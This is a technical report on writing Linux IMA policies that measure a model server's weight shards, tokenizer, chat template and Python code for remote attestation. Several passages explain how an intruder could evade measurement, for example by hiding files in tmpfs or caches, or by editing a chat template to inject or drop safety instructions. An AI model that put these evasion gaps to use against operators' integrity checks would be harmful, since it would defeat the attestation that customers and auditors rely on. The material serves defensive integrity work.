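# Measuring model weight files and inference programs with Linux IMA policies

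## What does IMA record, and which files make up a model server?

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is a Linux kernel subsystem that computes a hash of a file when a program opens or runs it, and adds the hash to a list that a remote party can check. IBM developed it in the 2000s, and administrators have mostly used it to confirm that a server runs the software it should. Linux kernel documentation (2008) describes IMA's targets as "executables and other sensitive system files". A language model's weights aren't usually considered either of these, but IMA can record them in the same way because the kernel handles them like any other files. A customer or auditor can then compare the recorded hashes with those of the model the operator claims to serve.

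### Hashes, the TPM and the extend operation

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes long whether the input is a one-line text file or several gigabytes of weights. Equal inputs always give equal digests. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, or to build an input that has a chosen one. (SHA-1, an older function that still appears in IMA's output, is weaker, and researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest in 2017.) A verifier, the remote party that does the checking, can therefore recognise a file without having a copy of it if it holds a reference value, which is a digest it already accepts as belonging to that file.

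A list of digests in the memory of the machine under examination proves little by itself, since whoever controls the machine can edit the list. IMA therefore ties it to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or the virtual equivalent that a cloud host gives to a virtual machine. The chip has between eight and 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), each large enough for one digest, according to Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. IMA uses PCR 10 unless someone configures it otherwise. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it:

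new PCR = H(old PCR || digest)

Here H is the hash function and || concatenates two byte strings. The register starts at zero when the machine boots, and its value then depends on every digest that has gone into it and on their order.

Suppose that IMA has recorded three files, with digests d1, d2 and d3, and write R0 for the register's starting value. (The kernel in fact feeds in a digest of the whole record, which also covers the file's path, but the argument is the same.) PCR 10 now holds

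R3 = H(H(H(R0 || d1) || d2) || d3)

The verifier sends the machine a random number and requests a quote. The TPM puts the register's value and the random number into one structure and signs it with a key that only the chip holds. The machine returns the quote together with the list. The verifier then replays the list by repeating the calculation above with the digests it has received, and compares the result with the signed value.

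Suppose the second file is a weight file that an intruder has altered. When the server opened it, the kernel extended the register with the altered file's digest. The intruder, who now has full control of user space, can delete the second record before the list is sent or replace its digest with the genuine file's. In either case, replaying the list gives a value other than R3. To make the two match, the intruder would have to extend the register to the value that the doctored list produces, which means finding an x for which H(R3 || x) equals that value. The hash function makes this infeasible. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of their guide to the TPM, that nobody can remove a measurement because the extend calculation is a one-way hash. A quote from before the intrusion would not help the intruder, because it contains the wrong random number.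 A reboot clears the register, but the kernel then starts a new list and measures the altered file again at its next use.

The list itself therefore needs no protection against editing. Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete* describes a feature of Linux 7.2 and later that lets user space move records out of kernel memory. The feature relies on the TPM to protect the records' integrity wherever they are stored. The operator still has to guard against losing records, because a verifier cannot replay a list with a gap in it.

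The verifier needs the list because the register's value depends on the order in which files are measured. Firmware runs the same steps in the same order at each start, so a verifier can compare its register with a single known good value. An operating system rarely opens its files in exactly the same order twice, and a model server that reads several weight files in parallel does not. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore expect a verifier of operating-system measurements to confirm the list first and then judge each entry separately.

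### Measurement, appraisal and audit

IMA has three functions. The administrator chooses among them in a policy, a set of rules that the kernel checks each use of a file against. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, in the IMA documentation, describes the functions as follows.

IMA's measurement function produces the measurement list. When a use of a file matches a measure rule, the kernel hashes the file's contents, appends a record to the list and extends the PCR, unless it has already recorded the same measurement. Measurement does not block access to the file or compare the digest with an expected value. The verifier makes that comparison, and measurement is of little use without a TPM and an independent verifier.

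Appraisal checks files locally, without a TPM or a remote party. The kernel checks the file against a hash or signature stored in its `security.ima` extended attribute and refuses access with "Permission denied" if they do not match. Audit writes the file's hash to the system's ordinary audit log, along with the process, user and command that triggered the rule. The log is useful for later investigation, but the TPM provides no evidence that it is intact.

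The rest of this report covers measurement, which records files but does not block them. This is useful on a model server because an operator can replace a model at short notice and IMA will add new records to the list, whereas a strict appraisal rule would stop the server until someone signed the new files. Measurement and appraisal have separate rules, so an operator can use both. However, an outside party learns about the files through measurement. Appraisal refuses files inside the machine, so an outsider would need evidence that the kernel was enforcing appraisal before relying on it.

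### One record, field by field

IMA can write its records in several formats, which it calls templates. The default is `ima-ng`, and Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Template Management Mechanism* defines it as a file digest followed by a file name. In the text version of the list, which the kernel exposes as `/sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements`, a weight file might appear like this (the digests are invented and shortened):

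```
10 7c1e…d04b ima-ng sha256:94af…2e61 /models/example-70b/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors
```

Linux kernel documentation lists the fields of such a line in order: register, template digest, template name, and the template's data.

| Field | In the example | Content |
|---|---|---|
| PCR number | `10` | The register that the record belongs to |
| Template digest | `7c1e…d04b` | A hash over the file digest and the path together |
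| Template name | `ima-ng` | The format of the fields that come after it |
| File digest | `sha256:94af…2e61` | The hash algorithm, and the hash of the file's contents |
| Path | `/models/example-70b/…` | The name by which the kernel reached the file |

It is easy to mix up the two digests. A verifier looks up the file digest among its reference values. The template digest is what the kernel sends to the TPM, and it is therefore the "digest" in the extend formula. Zohar and Hall, in *ima_crypto.c*, part of the mainline kernel source (here as of August 2025), compute it over the data fields in order, each with its length in front as a four-byte number. Sassu (2013), in *ima_template_lib.c*, in the version that belongs to Linux 6.19.6, supplies the exact bytes of those fields. For the line above the calculation is

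template digest = H(40 || "sha256:" || 0 || file digest || 53 || path || 0)

The first field is 40 bytes long because it holds seven characters for the algorithm's name and the colon, a zero byte, and a 32-byte SHA-256 hash. The second is 53 bytes long because it holds the 52-character path and a closing zero byte. With a 4-byte length value for each field, the whole input is 101 bytes, although the file itself is several gigabytes.

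Since the path is part of this input, nobody can alter a path in the list without breaking the replay. But a path is not a good way to identify a file, because a file can have several names, and anybody with the right to rename a directory can put last year's weights where this year's should be. IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* calls the recorded path a hint and leaves identification to the file's hash. Matching on paths can also confuse two different names, because Linux 6.19.6 replaces each space in a name with an underscore to keep the fields in the text list distinct. `my model` and `my_model` therefore look the same.

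A verifier also has to know which hash function produced the template digest. A TPM 2.0 chip can keep a separate set of registers, called a bank, for each algorithm, and current kernels calculate one template digest per bank. The measurement list whose file name has no algorithm suffix shows only the SHA-1 template digest, even on a machine whose TPM has no active SHA-1 bank. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, separate lists for each algorithm, such as `ascii_runtime_measurements_sha256`, were added somewhere between kernels 6.10.6 and 6.10.11. On kernels without these lists, the verifier can calculate the SHA-256 template digest from the file digest and the path. Some older kernels instead extended the SHA-256 bank with the 20-byte SHA-1 value and twelve zero bytes of padding, which an earlier edition of *IMA Event Log* lists as "Type 1", so a verifier written for one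 scheme will reject a machine that uses the other even if it hasn't been tampered with.

A template digest of all zeros marks a violation. For instance, one program may have had the file open for writing when another opened it for reading, so a digest of the file might not match what the second program read. In such cases the kernel extends the register with all ones, and the verifier must do the same when it replays the log.

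An `ima-ng` record has no field for the time, the user or the process. A verifier can learn from the line above that something on the machine opened a file with these contents in a way that matched the policy, but not whether it was the model server or a backup job. The record also does not cover what happens to the data later. IMA cannot detect changes to memory after the first access, according to its documentation.

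All of this assumes that the kernel is genuine, because a modified kernel could extend the register with the right digest while giving the server a different file. After an ordinary boot, the list therefore begins with a record named `boot_aggregate`, which links the list to the software that started the machine. Its digest is a hash over PCRs 0 to 7, where the firmware and early boot stages record their measurements. For algorithms other than SHA-1, the hash also covers PCRs 8 and 9, which typically hold measurements of the kernel and its command line. If there is no TPM, the kernel fills the digest with zeros, according to a comment in *ima_init.c* (Sailer, van Doorn and Zohar).

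### What an inference server reads from disk

An inference server is a program that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used servers, are mainly Python programs, while llama.cpp comes with a compiled server. All three need mostly the same kinds of files.

| Files | Typical names | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model-00001-of-00030.safetensors`, or a `.gguf` file | The numbers that training produced |
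| Configuration | `config.json`, `generation_config.json` | The shape of the network; default sampling settings |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | How text becomes numbers and numbers become text |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja` | How a conversation becomes one string of text |
| Adapters | `adapter_model.safetensors`, `adapter_config.json` | Small additions that modify the weights |
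| Executable | `/usr/bin/python3`, or `llama-server` | The process that does the work |
| Python source | `.py` files, and compiled `.pyc` files | The server's logic, and sometimes the model's |
| Shared libraries | `.so` files, among them PyTorch's and the GPU vendor's | The arithmetic, and access to the GPU |

The weights make up nearly all of the bytes. Publishers of large models usually split them into several files, called shards. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the name, type and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no code. Older PyTorch checkpoints are based on Python's pickle format, and loading one can run code that its author put inside, so for security purposes such a file is both program and data. GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, normally packs the tokenizer, chat template and main settings into the same file as the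 weights. This conveniently lets one digest cover them all, but correcting the template changes the digest of the entire file.

A small adapter file can change how a model behaves while every weight shard still matches its published digest. The most common kind, LoRA, consists of pairs of thin matrices that the server adds to the existing weights, and it often takes up less than one per cent of the space of the full model. Some servers can load an adapter while they are running. A verifier that checks only for the expected shards, and not for other files the server opened, would miss it.

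Python keeps a compiled copy of each module in a `.pyc` file, and by default it checks only the date and size of the source file before running that copy. The server may therefore open the `.pyc` file without ever opening the `.py` file that a reviewer has read. Some models also come with Python source in the model directory, which the server executes if the operator permits it. Several frameworks compile GPU code at run time and save it in a cache directory for the next start. These cached files are specific to the machine and its software versions, so it is hard to see where a verifier would get reference values for them.

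Like the weights, the tokenizer and chat template give anyone who can edit them a good deal of control over the model. A tokenizer assigns a number to each fragment of text, and the model works only with those numbers. If someone swaps the vocabulary entries for "yes" and "no", a model that outputs the number for "no" when asked whether a payment is permitted will print "yes", even though its weights are unchanged.

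A chat template is even more flexible because it is a small program, usually written in Jinja, a templating language with conditions and loops. The template takes the messages of a conversation, adds markers to show who wrote each one, and often puts a default instruction at the top. A one-line edit can add an instruction to every conversation, leave out the operator's safety instructions, or do either only when the user's message contains a certain word. The model receives the result as part of its input. Accidental errors can also do damage. If the marker at the end of a turn is wrong, a sound model can keep generating text past its answer or perform noticeably worse than it did in evaluation.

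So to check whether a server runs the tested model, a verifier needs the digests of a few kilobytes of text as much as those of the weights. Even these digests leave out anything that does not come from a file. Command-line options and environment variables can change the sampling settings or point the server to another template elsewhere on the disk. An `ima-ng` record would show that template if the policy covers its location, but would not show the option that selected it.

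### The example server

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number. At two bytes apiece the weights come to 140 GB, in 30 safetensors shards of about 4.7 GB. Ten small files accompany them:

- `config.json`, `generation_config.json` and `model.safetensors.index.json`, which records the shard that holds each array;
- `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json`, `special_tokens_map.json`, `added_tokens.json`, `vocab.json` and `merges.txt`;
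- `chat_template.jinja`.

The 40 files are in the directory `/models/example-70b`, on a filesystem that holds only models. The models have their own filesystem because an IMA rule can select files by filesystem or owner, but not by path. Its UUID, an identifier assigned when the filesystem is created, is `8bcbe394-4f13-4144-be8e-5aa9ea2ce2f6`, the sample value from the kernel's policy documentation.

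A Python program serves the model. Its interpreter, source and libraries are on the system disk, and it runs as an unprivileged user (user ID 990), as a network service should. The default policy in the Linux kernel documentation measures programs and executable mappings for all users, but it measures files opened for reading only when root opens them. On the example server, it would therefore record the Python interpreter and the shared libraries but none of the model's 40 files.

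## How is a policy written to cover weights, tokenizers and server programs?

One line of policy is enough to make IMA record the example server's weights and tokenizer:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=8bcbe394-4f13-4144-be8e-5aa9ea2ce2f6
```

Whenever a process opens a file for reading on the filesystem with this UUID, the kernel hashes the file and adds a record. The programs that serve the model need about a dozen more policy lines. The kernel checks the lines in order, so a correct rule in the wrong place can have no effect.

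### The grammar of a rule

Linux kernel documentation gives the form of a rule as an action followed by conditions. The actions come in pairs: `measure` and `dont_measure`, `appraise` and `dont_appraise`, `audit` and `dont_audit`, `hash` and `dont_hash`. Only the first pair affects the measurement list. The `func` condition selects the hook, which is the point in the kernel where the rule applies. These are the ones that matter on a model server:

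| `func` | When the kernel calls IMA | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `BPRM_CHECK` | Before it runs a file as a program | `/usr/bin/python3` |
| `MMAP_CHECK` | When a process maps a file into memory as executable code | PyTorch's `.so` files |
| `FILE_CHECK` | When a process opens a file | A weight shard, `tokenizer.json`, a `.py` file |
| `MODULE_CHECK` | When a process loads a kernel module from a file | The GPU driver |
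| `FIRMWARE_CHECK` | When a driver loads firmware | The GPU's firmware |
| `POLICY_CHECK` | When someone loads an IMA policy | The policy below |
| `CRITICAL_DATA` | When security state inside the kernel changes | SELinux's settings |

The first three rows correspond to the kernel functions `ima_bprm_check`, `ima_file_mmap` and `ima_file_check`, which Sailer, Hallyn and colleagues list at the top of *ima_main.c*. Older policies use `FILE_MMAP` instead of `MMAP_CHECK`, and the kernel still accepts the older name.

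The `mask` condition limits a rule to certain kinds of access. `MAY_READ` matches a file that a process opens only for reading, while `^MAY_READ` also matches a file opened for both reading and writing. This matters for weights because some array libraries can open a file in read-write mode even if they never change it, and a rule with plain `MAY_READ` would miss that. IMA documentation describes `mask` as legal only with `FILE_CHECK`, but the kernel's built-in policy also combines it with `BPRM_CHECK` and `MMAP_CHECK`.

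The remaining conditions describe the file, its filesystem or the process, and a rule matches only if all its conditions hold. A few options change the record instead. `template=` sets its format, `digest_type=verity` replaces the file hash with an fs-verity digest, and `pcr=` sends the record to a register other than PCR 10. IMA documentation reports that a 6.2.14 kernel accepted register numbers up to 63, although a typical TPM has none above 23. Registers 16 and 23 are a poor choice because software can reset them.

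For each use of a file, the kernel reads the policy from the top. It takes the first measure or `dont_measure` rule that matches and ignores the later ones, and it does the same separately for appraisal and audit. If no rule matches, IMA records nothing. Suppose the model filesystem is ext4, whose type number is 0xEF53, and someone writes

```
dont_measure fsmagic=0xEF53
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=8bcbe394-4f13-4144-be8e-5aa9ea2ce2f6
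```

The second line never takes effect, because every file it could match has already matched the first. If the two lines are swapped, IMA measures the models and skips the other ext4 disks.

"Each use" means each call to a hook, and what an administrator sees as one event can involve several calls. To start the Python interpreter, the kernel opens the file for execution (`FILE_CHECK` with `MAY_EXEC`), prepares to run it (`BPRM_CHECK`) and maps its code (`MMAP_CHECK`). An exclusion that names `FILE_CHECK` therefore does not affect the other two hooks, while an exclusion with no `func` applies to all three.

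### Selecting a model directory without its path

The IMA policy grammar has no path condition, so an administrator can't write a rule with `path=/models/*`. Rules can instead select files by filesystem, owner, reader or security label.

| Condition | What it selects on the example server | How a model file can escape |
|---|---|---|
| `fsuuid=` | All 40 model files, whoever reads them | Someone copies it to another disk |
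| `fsname=`, `fsmagic=` | Every file on every filesystem of one type | It is on a filesystem of another type |
| `fs_subtype=` | Nothing, since the models are on a local disk | The FUSE program reports another name |
| `fowner=`, `fgroup=` | Files that belong to a chosen user or group | Someone changes the owner |
| `uid=`, `euid=` | Everything the server reads, on any disk | The server runs as another user |
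| `obj_type=` | Files with a chosen SELinux label | The label is wrong or missing |
| `subj_type=` | Everything that a labelled process reads | The process runs under another label |

For the example server, `fsuuid` is the best choice for the weights because the models have their own filesystem. The rule automatically covers any new file there, including an unannounced adapter. Most formatting tools let an administrator choose the UUID, so a fleet can share one policy. Network filesystems and FUSE mounts often have no UUID for the rule to match.

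`fsname` and `fsmagic` identify only the type of a filesystem. IMA documentation recommends `fsname` for types such as XFS, whose magic numbers the kernel doesn't publish. If the system disk and the model disk are both XFS, a rule with `fsname=xfs` records reads from both, so the condition is more useful for excluding filesystem types.

Many operators keep their weights in object storage and mount it through FUSE, which lets an ordinary program supply the contents of a filesystem. All such mounts have the type `fuse`, but the `fs_subtype` condition can tell them apart, so a policy can, for instance, measure a mount that holds models but not one that holds users' home directories. The condition entered the kernel source in October 2025, and Zohar (2025), in *[GIT PULL] integrity* submitted it for Linux 6.19. It requires an exact match with a string that the FUSE program itself supplies. Horn's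 *ima* commit, which added the condition, therefore advises administrators to restrict or audit who can mount FUSE filesystems. Even when a rule selects the right FUSE file, the measurement is weak evidence of what the kernel later reads. IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* points out that the data the kernel sees at open may differ from the data it gets later, because a program produces both.

Matching files by owner is the closest a rule can come to selecting a single directory on a shared disk. An administrator can create a user for models, make it the owner of everything under `/models`, and set `fowner=` to that user's numeric ID. But the rule will miss any file that someone adds without changing its owner, and that person probably won't notice.

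The `uid` condition matches the user ID of the process that opens the file. If the server runs as user 990, a rule with `uid=990` covers the weights, the tokenizer, the Python source and any adapter the server loads from an unexpected place. The drawback is that it also covers temporary files and caches. The worked policy uses both `uid` and `fsuuid`, which complements it by matching files according to the filesystem that holds them.

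SELinux, a security module that attaches a label to every file and process, can turn a path into something that IMA can match. If the SELinux policy defines a type named, say, `model_file_t`, an administrator can assign it to a directory and then select it:

```
semanage fcontext -a -t model_file_t '/models(/.*)?'
restorecon -R /models
```

The IMA rule is then `measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ obj_type=model_file_t`. Smack, a simpler labelling module, gives each file or process a single label, which IMA rules match through `obj_user=` and `subj_user=`. AppArmor, Ubuntu's default, doesn't label files, so `obj_type` is useless there.

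A rule that matches files by label depends on the SELinux module that defines the label, and an administrator can easily break the rule by removing that module. On kernels before 6.19, IMA could then treat the label condition as satisfied by every file. This produced extra records with a measure rule and would have suppressed records with a `dont_measure` rule, which is worse. Zohar's list for 6.19 includes a fix that makes IMA ignore rules with undefined labels. So on 6.19 and later, removing the module that defines `model_file_t` ends the measurement of the weights. If the policy has a `CRITICAL_DATA` rule, as the worked policy below does, the measurement list at least gets a record that SELinux's policy changed. The example server avoids this dependency by using `fsuuid`.

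### Why the default policies miss the weights

According to IMA documentation, a Linux kernel that boots without an `ima_policy` option has no built-in rules. The policy that the kernel documentation prints as the default is therefore not in force unless someone requests it. Booting with `ima_policy=tcb` loads a built-in policy that is similar but not identical to the printed one. The name `tcb` stands for trusted computing base, the set of components that a system's security depends on.

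| | Printed default | Built-in `tcb` policy |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and executable mappings | All users | All users |
| Files opened for reading | `MAY_READ`, real user root | `^MAY_READ`, real or effective user root |
| Loading an IMA policy | No rule | `POLICY_CHECK` |
| tmpfs | Excluded for all hooks | Excluded for `FILE_CHECK` only, since Linux 6.14 |

Neither version records the example server's weights, because the server opens them as user 990 rather than root. If the server ran as root, as it does in many container images, both versions would record the weights, along with everything else root reads on that machine.

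The last row matters when an operator copies weights into tmpfs, an in-memory filesystem, to make the server restart faster. `/dev/shm` is a tmpfs, and so is `/tmp` on many distributions. Both policies skip files there even when root reads them. Before January 2025, the `tcb` policy's tmpfs line had no `func` condition, so it also suppressed records of programs. Someone could have copied `llama-server` to `/dev/shm` and run it without leaving a record. The developers narrowed the line after finding that it kept the kernel from recording the boot command line of a kexec, a restart directly into a new kernel. Vorel, in *[LTP] [PATCH] IMA*, made the same change to the policy of the Linux Test Project, where the line now reads `dont_measure fsmagic=0x1021994 func=FILE_CHECK`. IMA documentation still shows the older form.

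This restraint reflects the advice in IMA documentation to measure only stable, mostly read-only and well-known files, such as binaries and system configuration. Nobody can have a reference value for a log file that changes every second. Weights fit the advice well, since they don't change after publication and their digests are often public. The built-in policy leaves them out only because of which user account reads them.

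### A complete policy for the example server

The policy below assumes the example server also has a 2 GB filesystem for its logs and compile caches, with the invented UUID `5d1c7a02-93be-4e6f-a1d4-0b7c2e9f6a38`. Comments are on their own lines because kernels before 6.14 reject a comment at the end of a rule. The policy has no empty lines because the IMA documentation forbids them.

```
# Programs, libraries, drivers and the policy itself
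measure func=BPRM_CHECK
measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=MODULE_CHECK
measure func=FIRMWARE_CHECK
measure func=POLICY_CHECK
measure func=CRITICAL_DATA
# Weights, tokenizer, chat template and configuration
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=8bcbe394-4f13-4144-be8e-5aa9ea2ce2f6
# Logs and compile caches
dont_measure func=FILE_CHECK fsuuid=5d1c7a02-93be-4e6f-a1d4-0b7c2e9f6a38
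# proc, sysfs, selinuxfs, cgroup and cgroup2
dont_measure fsmagic=0x9fa0
dont_measure fsmagic=0x62656572
dont_measure fsmagic=0xf97cff8c
dont_measure fsmagic=0x27e0eb
dont_measure fsmagic=0x63677270
# tmpfs: files the server opens read-only, but not shared memory
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ uid=990 fsmagic=0x1021994
dont_measure func=FILE_CHECK fsmagic=0x1021994
# Python source and anything else the server reads
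measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=990
```

The **`BPRM_CHECK`** line records every program that anyone starts. According to the IMA documentation, it is preferable to `FILE_CHECK` with `MAY_EXEC` because the hook runs as late as possible, when nobody can still modify the file. If the server's start command is a script whose first line names Python, the kernel records both the script and the interpreter. If the command is `python3 serve.py`, this line records only `python3`.

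The `MMAP_CHECK` hook covers files mapped into memory as executable, including shared libraries and Python extension modules written in C or C++. Weights don't trigger it, even when a server maps them, because the server maps them as data.

Linux 6.3 added a related hook, `MMAP_CHECK_REQPROT`. It checks the permissions a program requested for a mapping, while `MMAP_CHECK` checks the permissions the kernel applies. These can differ because, for some old binaries, the kernel adds execute permission to every readable mapping. For about a decade, a bug made `MMAP_CHECK` use the requested permissions. The developers restored the intended behaviour in 6.3 and kept the old one under the new name for verifiers that couldn't handle the extra records. The two hooks rarely give different results on a 64-bit server, and there is no reason to use `MMAP_CHECK_REQPROT` in a new policy.

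A process can also map a library as data and later make the mapping executable. IMA can't measure the file at that point. On the example server, the last line of the policy covers this case because the process has to open the library for reading before mapping it.

Of the other four hooks, `MODULE_CHECK` and `FIRMWARE_CHECK` cover the GPU driver and the firmware it loads from disk. According to the IMA documentation, `MODULE_CHECK` works only when the loading tool gives the kernel a file, through the `finit_module` system call. The older `init_module` call gives the kernel a block of memory, which IMA doesn't measure. `POLICY_CHECK` and `CRITICAL_DATA` record the policy itself, as described below.

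These six lines come before all the `dont_measure` lines so that IMA still records programs in tmpfs. A newer edition of *IMA Policy* recommends this order for every rule except those for `FILE_CHECK`.

The rule for the model filesystem has no `uid` condition, so a backup job that reads the shards will also cause the kernel to hash them. But this also means a server can't avoid the rule by running under a different user.

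**Logs and caches.** A running server's log usually causes no problem because the server opens it only for writing, which no rule here matches. Compile caches do, because the server reads them back at the next start and a verifier has no reference values for them. Excluding them weakens the policy, since they contain GPU code and an intruder can put a model file anywhere that the server can write and IMA ignores. The 2 GB limit keeps out a 4.7 GB shard, but a LoRA adapter or a chat template would fit easily. A stricter operator could delete the exclusion and accept records that no verifier can match. Compiled libraries in the cache remain covered either way, because the exclusion applies only to `FILE_CHECK`.

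With SELinux, the rule `dont_measure func=FILE_CHECK obj_type=var_log_t` excludes logs by label, so they do not need a separate filesystem. The Linux kernel documentation gives a similar rule as an example.

`/proc` and `/sys` are pseudo-filesystems containing text that the kernel generates on each read. The built-in policy must exclude more pseudo-filesystems than this policy does because it covers root's file access everywhere. User 990 has no reason to access most of them.

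Excluding tmpfs entirely would let anyone hide weights in `/dev/shm`. Measuring everything there would be worse, because IMA would also hash the shared-memory files that PyTorch's worker processes use to exchange data, sometimes gigabytes at a time. Processes normally open those files for reading and writing, whereas weight loaders open shards for reading only. The tmpfs rule therefore uses the exact mask `MAY_READ`, and the next line excludes everything else on tmpfs. A modified loader could get around this heuristic by opening its file in read-write mode.

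The last line covers everything else that user 990 reads, including the Python source, settings under `/etc`, and model files outside `/models`. Libraries also match this line when the server opens them, but IMA doesn't record them twice because the second measurement would be identical to the first.

The policy has no rule for root's other reads. Adding one would put the service's unit file, which on most distributions holds the server's command-line options, on the measurement list, but would make the list much longer. On systems with SELinux, the narrower rule `measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ obj_type=systemd_unit_file_t` records the unit files and little else. Without either rule, root can start a second server under another user, with weights on another disk, and the list will contain at most that server's programs and libraries.

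### Python source and AT_EXECVE_CHECK

The kernel does not distinguish Python modules from data files. When the server imports a module, the interpreter opens and reads a `.py` or `.pyc` file the same way it reads `tokenizer.json`, so no hook for program execution runs. A policy that measures "all executables" therefore records the interpreter but none of the Python code that makes it a model server. This is why the worked policy needs the `uid=990` line and why `FILE_CHECK` has to cover both source code and data.

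The `.pyc` files cause some trouble for whoever collects reference values. By default each one contains the modification time of its source file, so two machines with the same source can have different `.pyc` digests. Python 3.7 and later can write a hash of the source in place of the time:

```
python3 -m compileall --invalidation-mode checked-hash /opt/server
```

Machines with the same Python version should then produce the same files. In this mode the interpreter also opens the source at each import to check its hash, so IMA records both the `.py` file that a reviewer has read and the compiled copy.

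Linux 6.14 added `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, a flag for the `execveat` system call that lets a process check whether the kernel would permit a file to run, without running it. IMA treats this check as a `BPRM_CHECK`, so an interpreter can use it to make its scripts visible to IMA as programs. If Python made the call before each import, the first line of the worked policy would record every module, for every user and on every filesystem, and the `uid` rule would matter much less.

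This check works only if the interpreter makes the call, and CPython, the standard Python interpreter, didn't do so when Linux 6.14 came out. Since version 3.8, CPython's import system has opened its files through a function called `open_code`, and a C program that embeds Python can replace what this function does. An organisation that builds its own interpreter could therefore add the check there. The module files would then need execute permission, which Python source usually lacks. The check would also cover only regular imports, because a program can still read text from any file with `open` and pass it to `exec`. The verifier still gets the interpreter's digest from the measurement list, so it can tell whether the machine runs the version that makes the call.

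### Containers under one host policy

Containers share the host's kernel, and Linux 7.3 has one IMA policy and one measurement list for all of them. Whoever runs the host writes the rules, and a customer who rents a container can't add any. The conditions in those rules also have slightly different meanings for containers.

- **Filesystem.** When a container runtime makes the host's `/models` directory available inside a container through a bind mount, the files keep the UUID of their filesystem, and the `fsuuid` rule works unchanged. Weights that are part of the container image don't match it. The container sees its image through overlayfs, a filesystem that stacks the layers of the image, and a rule has to select these files with `fsname=overlay` or by user.
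- **User.** IMA compares the host's user numbers. If the runtime maps users so that 0 in the container is 100000 on the host, the server that calls itself 990 is 100990 to IMA, and `uid=990` matches nothing. For the same reason, root in such a container isn't root for the `tcb` policy.
- **Label.** Container tools commonly give all containers the same SELinux type, so `subj_type` can't separate the model server from its neighbours unless the operator assigns it a type of its own.
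- **Path.** The record shows the path as it appears inside the container. Two containers can each have a `/models/config.json` with different contents. If both mount the same file under different names, the list has one record, with the name that came first.

A rule such as `measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsname=overlay` would cover every image on the host, including other workloads' databases and temporary files. Adding `uid=100990` limits it to the model server. On a shared machine, it is simpler to keep weights out of images and mount them from one measured filesystem, which also means the kernel doesn't have to hash a separate copy for every image.

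### Loading and signing the policy

A policy usually goes in `/etc/ima/ima-policy`. The system loads this file early in boot, and its rules replace the built-in ones. The built-in policy covers programs that start before then, so it makes sense to boot with `ima_policy=tcb` as well. The option can be repeated, and adding `ima_policy=critical_data` includes the `CRITICAL_DATA` rule from the start.

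A mistake in this file is costly. According to IMA documentation, any malformed policy, even an empty file, prevents Linux from booting, and so can a rule that refers to an SELinux label that no longer exists. An administrator should therefore load a draft on a running machine first:

```
cat draft-policy > /sys/kernel/security/ima/policy
```

The kernel rejects a malformed rule with the error "Invalid argument", and `dmesg` shows the details. Red Hat's *Writing custom IMA policy* recommends a similar test for drafts without appraisal rules, because appraisal rules could lock the administrator out. A kernel built without `CONFIG_IMA_WRITE_POLICY` accepts only one custom policy per boot, so after a successful test the machine must be rebooted before it can load another.

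If the machine loaded `/etc/ima/ima-policy` at boot, later policies can only add rules at the end. The first matching rule wins, so an intruder who becomes root can't cancel the rule for the model filesystem by appending a `dont_measure` line. If the machine booted with only a built-in policy such as `tcb`, the first policy anyone loads replaces it completely, so an intruder with root could end nearly all measurement by loading a single harmless rule.

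A signature requirement closes that route. With the rule `appraise func=POLICY_CHECK appraise_type=imasig` in force, the kernel accepts a policy only if a key on its `.ima` keyring verifies the file's signature. The built-in `secure_boot` policy contains this rule. Since Linux 6.6, kernels with architecture-specific rules also demand a signed policy whenever UEFI Secure Boot is on, as the merge history of Zohar's *ima_policy.c* (2008) notes. The administrator signs the file and gives the kernel its path, because the kernel has to read the whole file to check it:

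```
evmctl ima_sign -a sha256 --key ima-private.pem /etc/ima/ima-policy
echo /etc/ima/ima-policy > /sys/kernel/security/ima/policy
```

Streaming the rules with `cat` no longer works in this configuration. The private key shouldn't be on the server, or root there could sign its own policy. For Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Red Hat's *Loading an IMA policy signed by your custom IMA key* also requires either that Secure Boot be on or that the kernel was started with `ima_policy=secure_boot`. In both cases, the administrator must have enrolled the certificate used to verify the signing key in the machine's firmware-backed key list.

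### Measuring the policy itself

A signature on the policy is enough for the local kernel, but a remote verifier needs to know which rules were in force. If no rule would have recorded an adapter, its absence from the measurement list is little evidence that it wasn't loaded. When the administrator loads the policy by path, a `measure func=POLICY_CHECK` rule makes the kernel record the policy file's digest as it would any other file's, and a verifier with a copy of the file can recognise it. The rule has to be active before the load, so a policy that contains it causes the next policy to be measured, but not itself. This is another reason to boot with `tcb`.

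Until recently, the list contained nothing about a new policy if root streamed its rules as text, because there was no file to hash. Two commits of 4 August 2026 address this.

With the first, the kernel records the text that a process writes to the policy file before parsing it, whether or not it then accepts the rules. This requires an active `POLICY_CHECK` rule, and the record's name is `ima_policy_written`. With the second, the kernel records the complete policy each time a new one takes effect, under the name `ima_policy_loaded`. This counts as critical data and requires a `CRITICAL_DATA` rule. Both records use the `ima-buf` template, which contains the measured data itself in hexadecimal as well as its digest. A verifier can thus read the rules directly from the list:

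```
grep ima_policy_loaded /sys/kernel/security/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements |
  tail -1 | cut -d' ' -f6 | xxd -r -p
```

Piping the output into `sha256sum` should give the digest in the record's fourth field.

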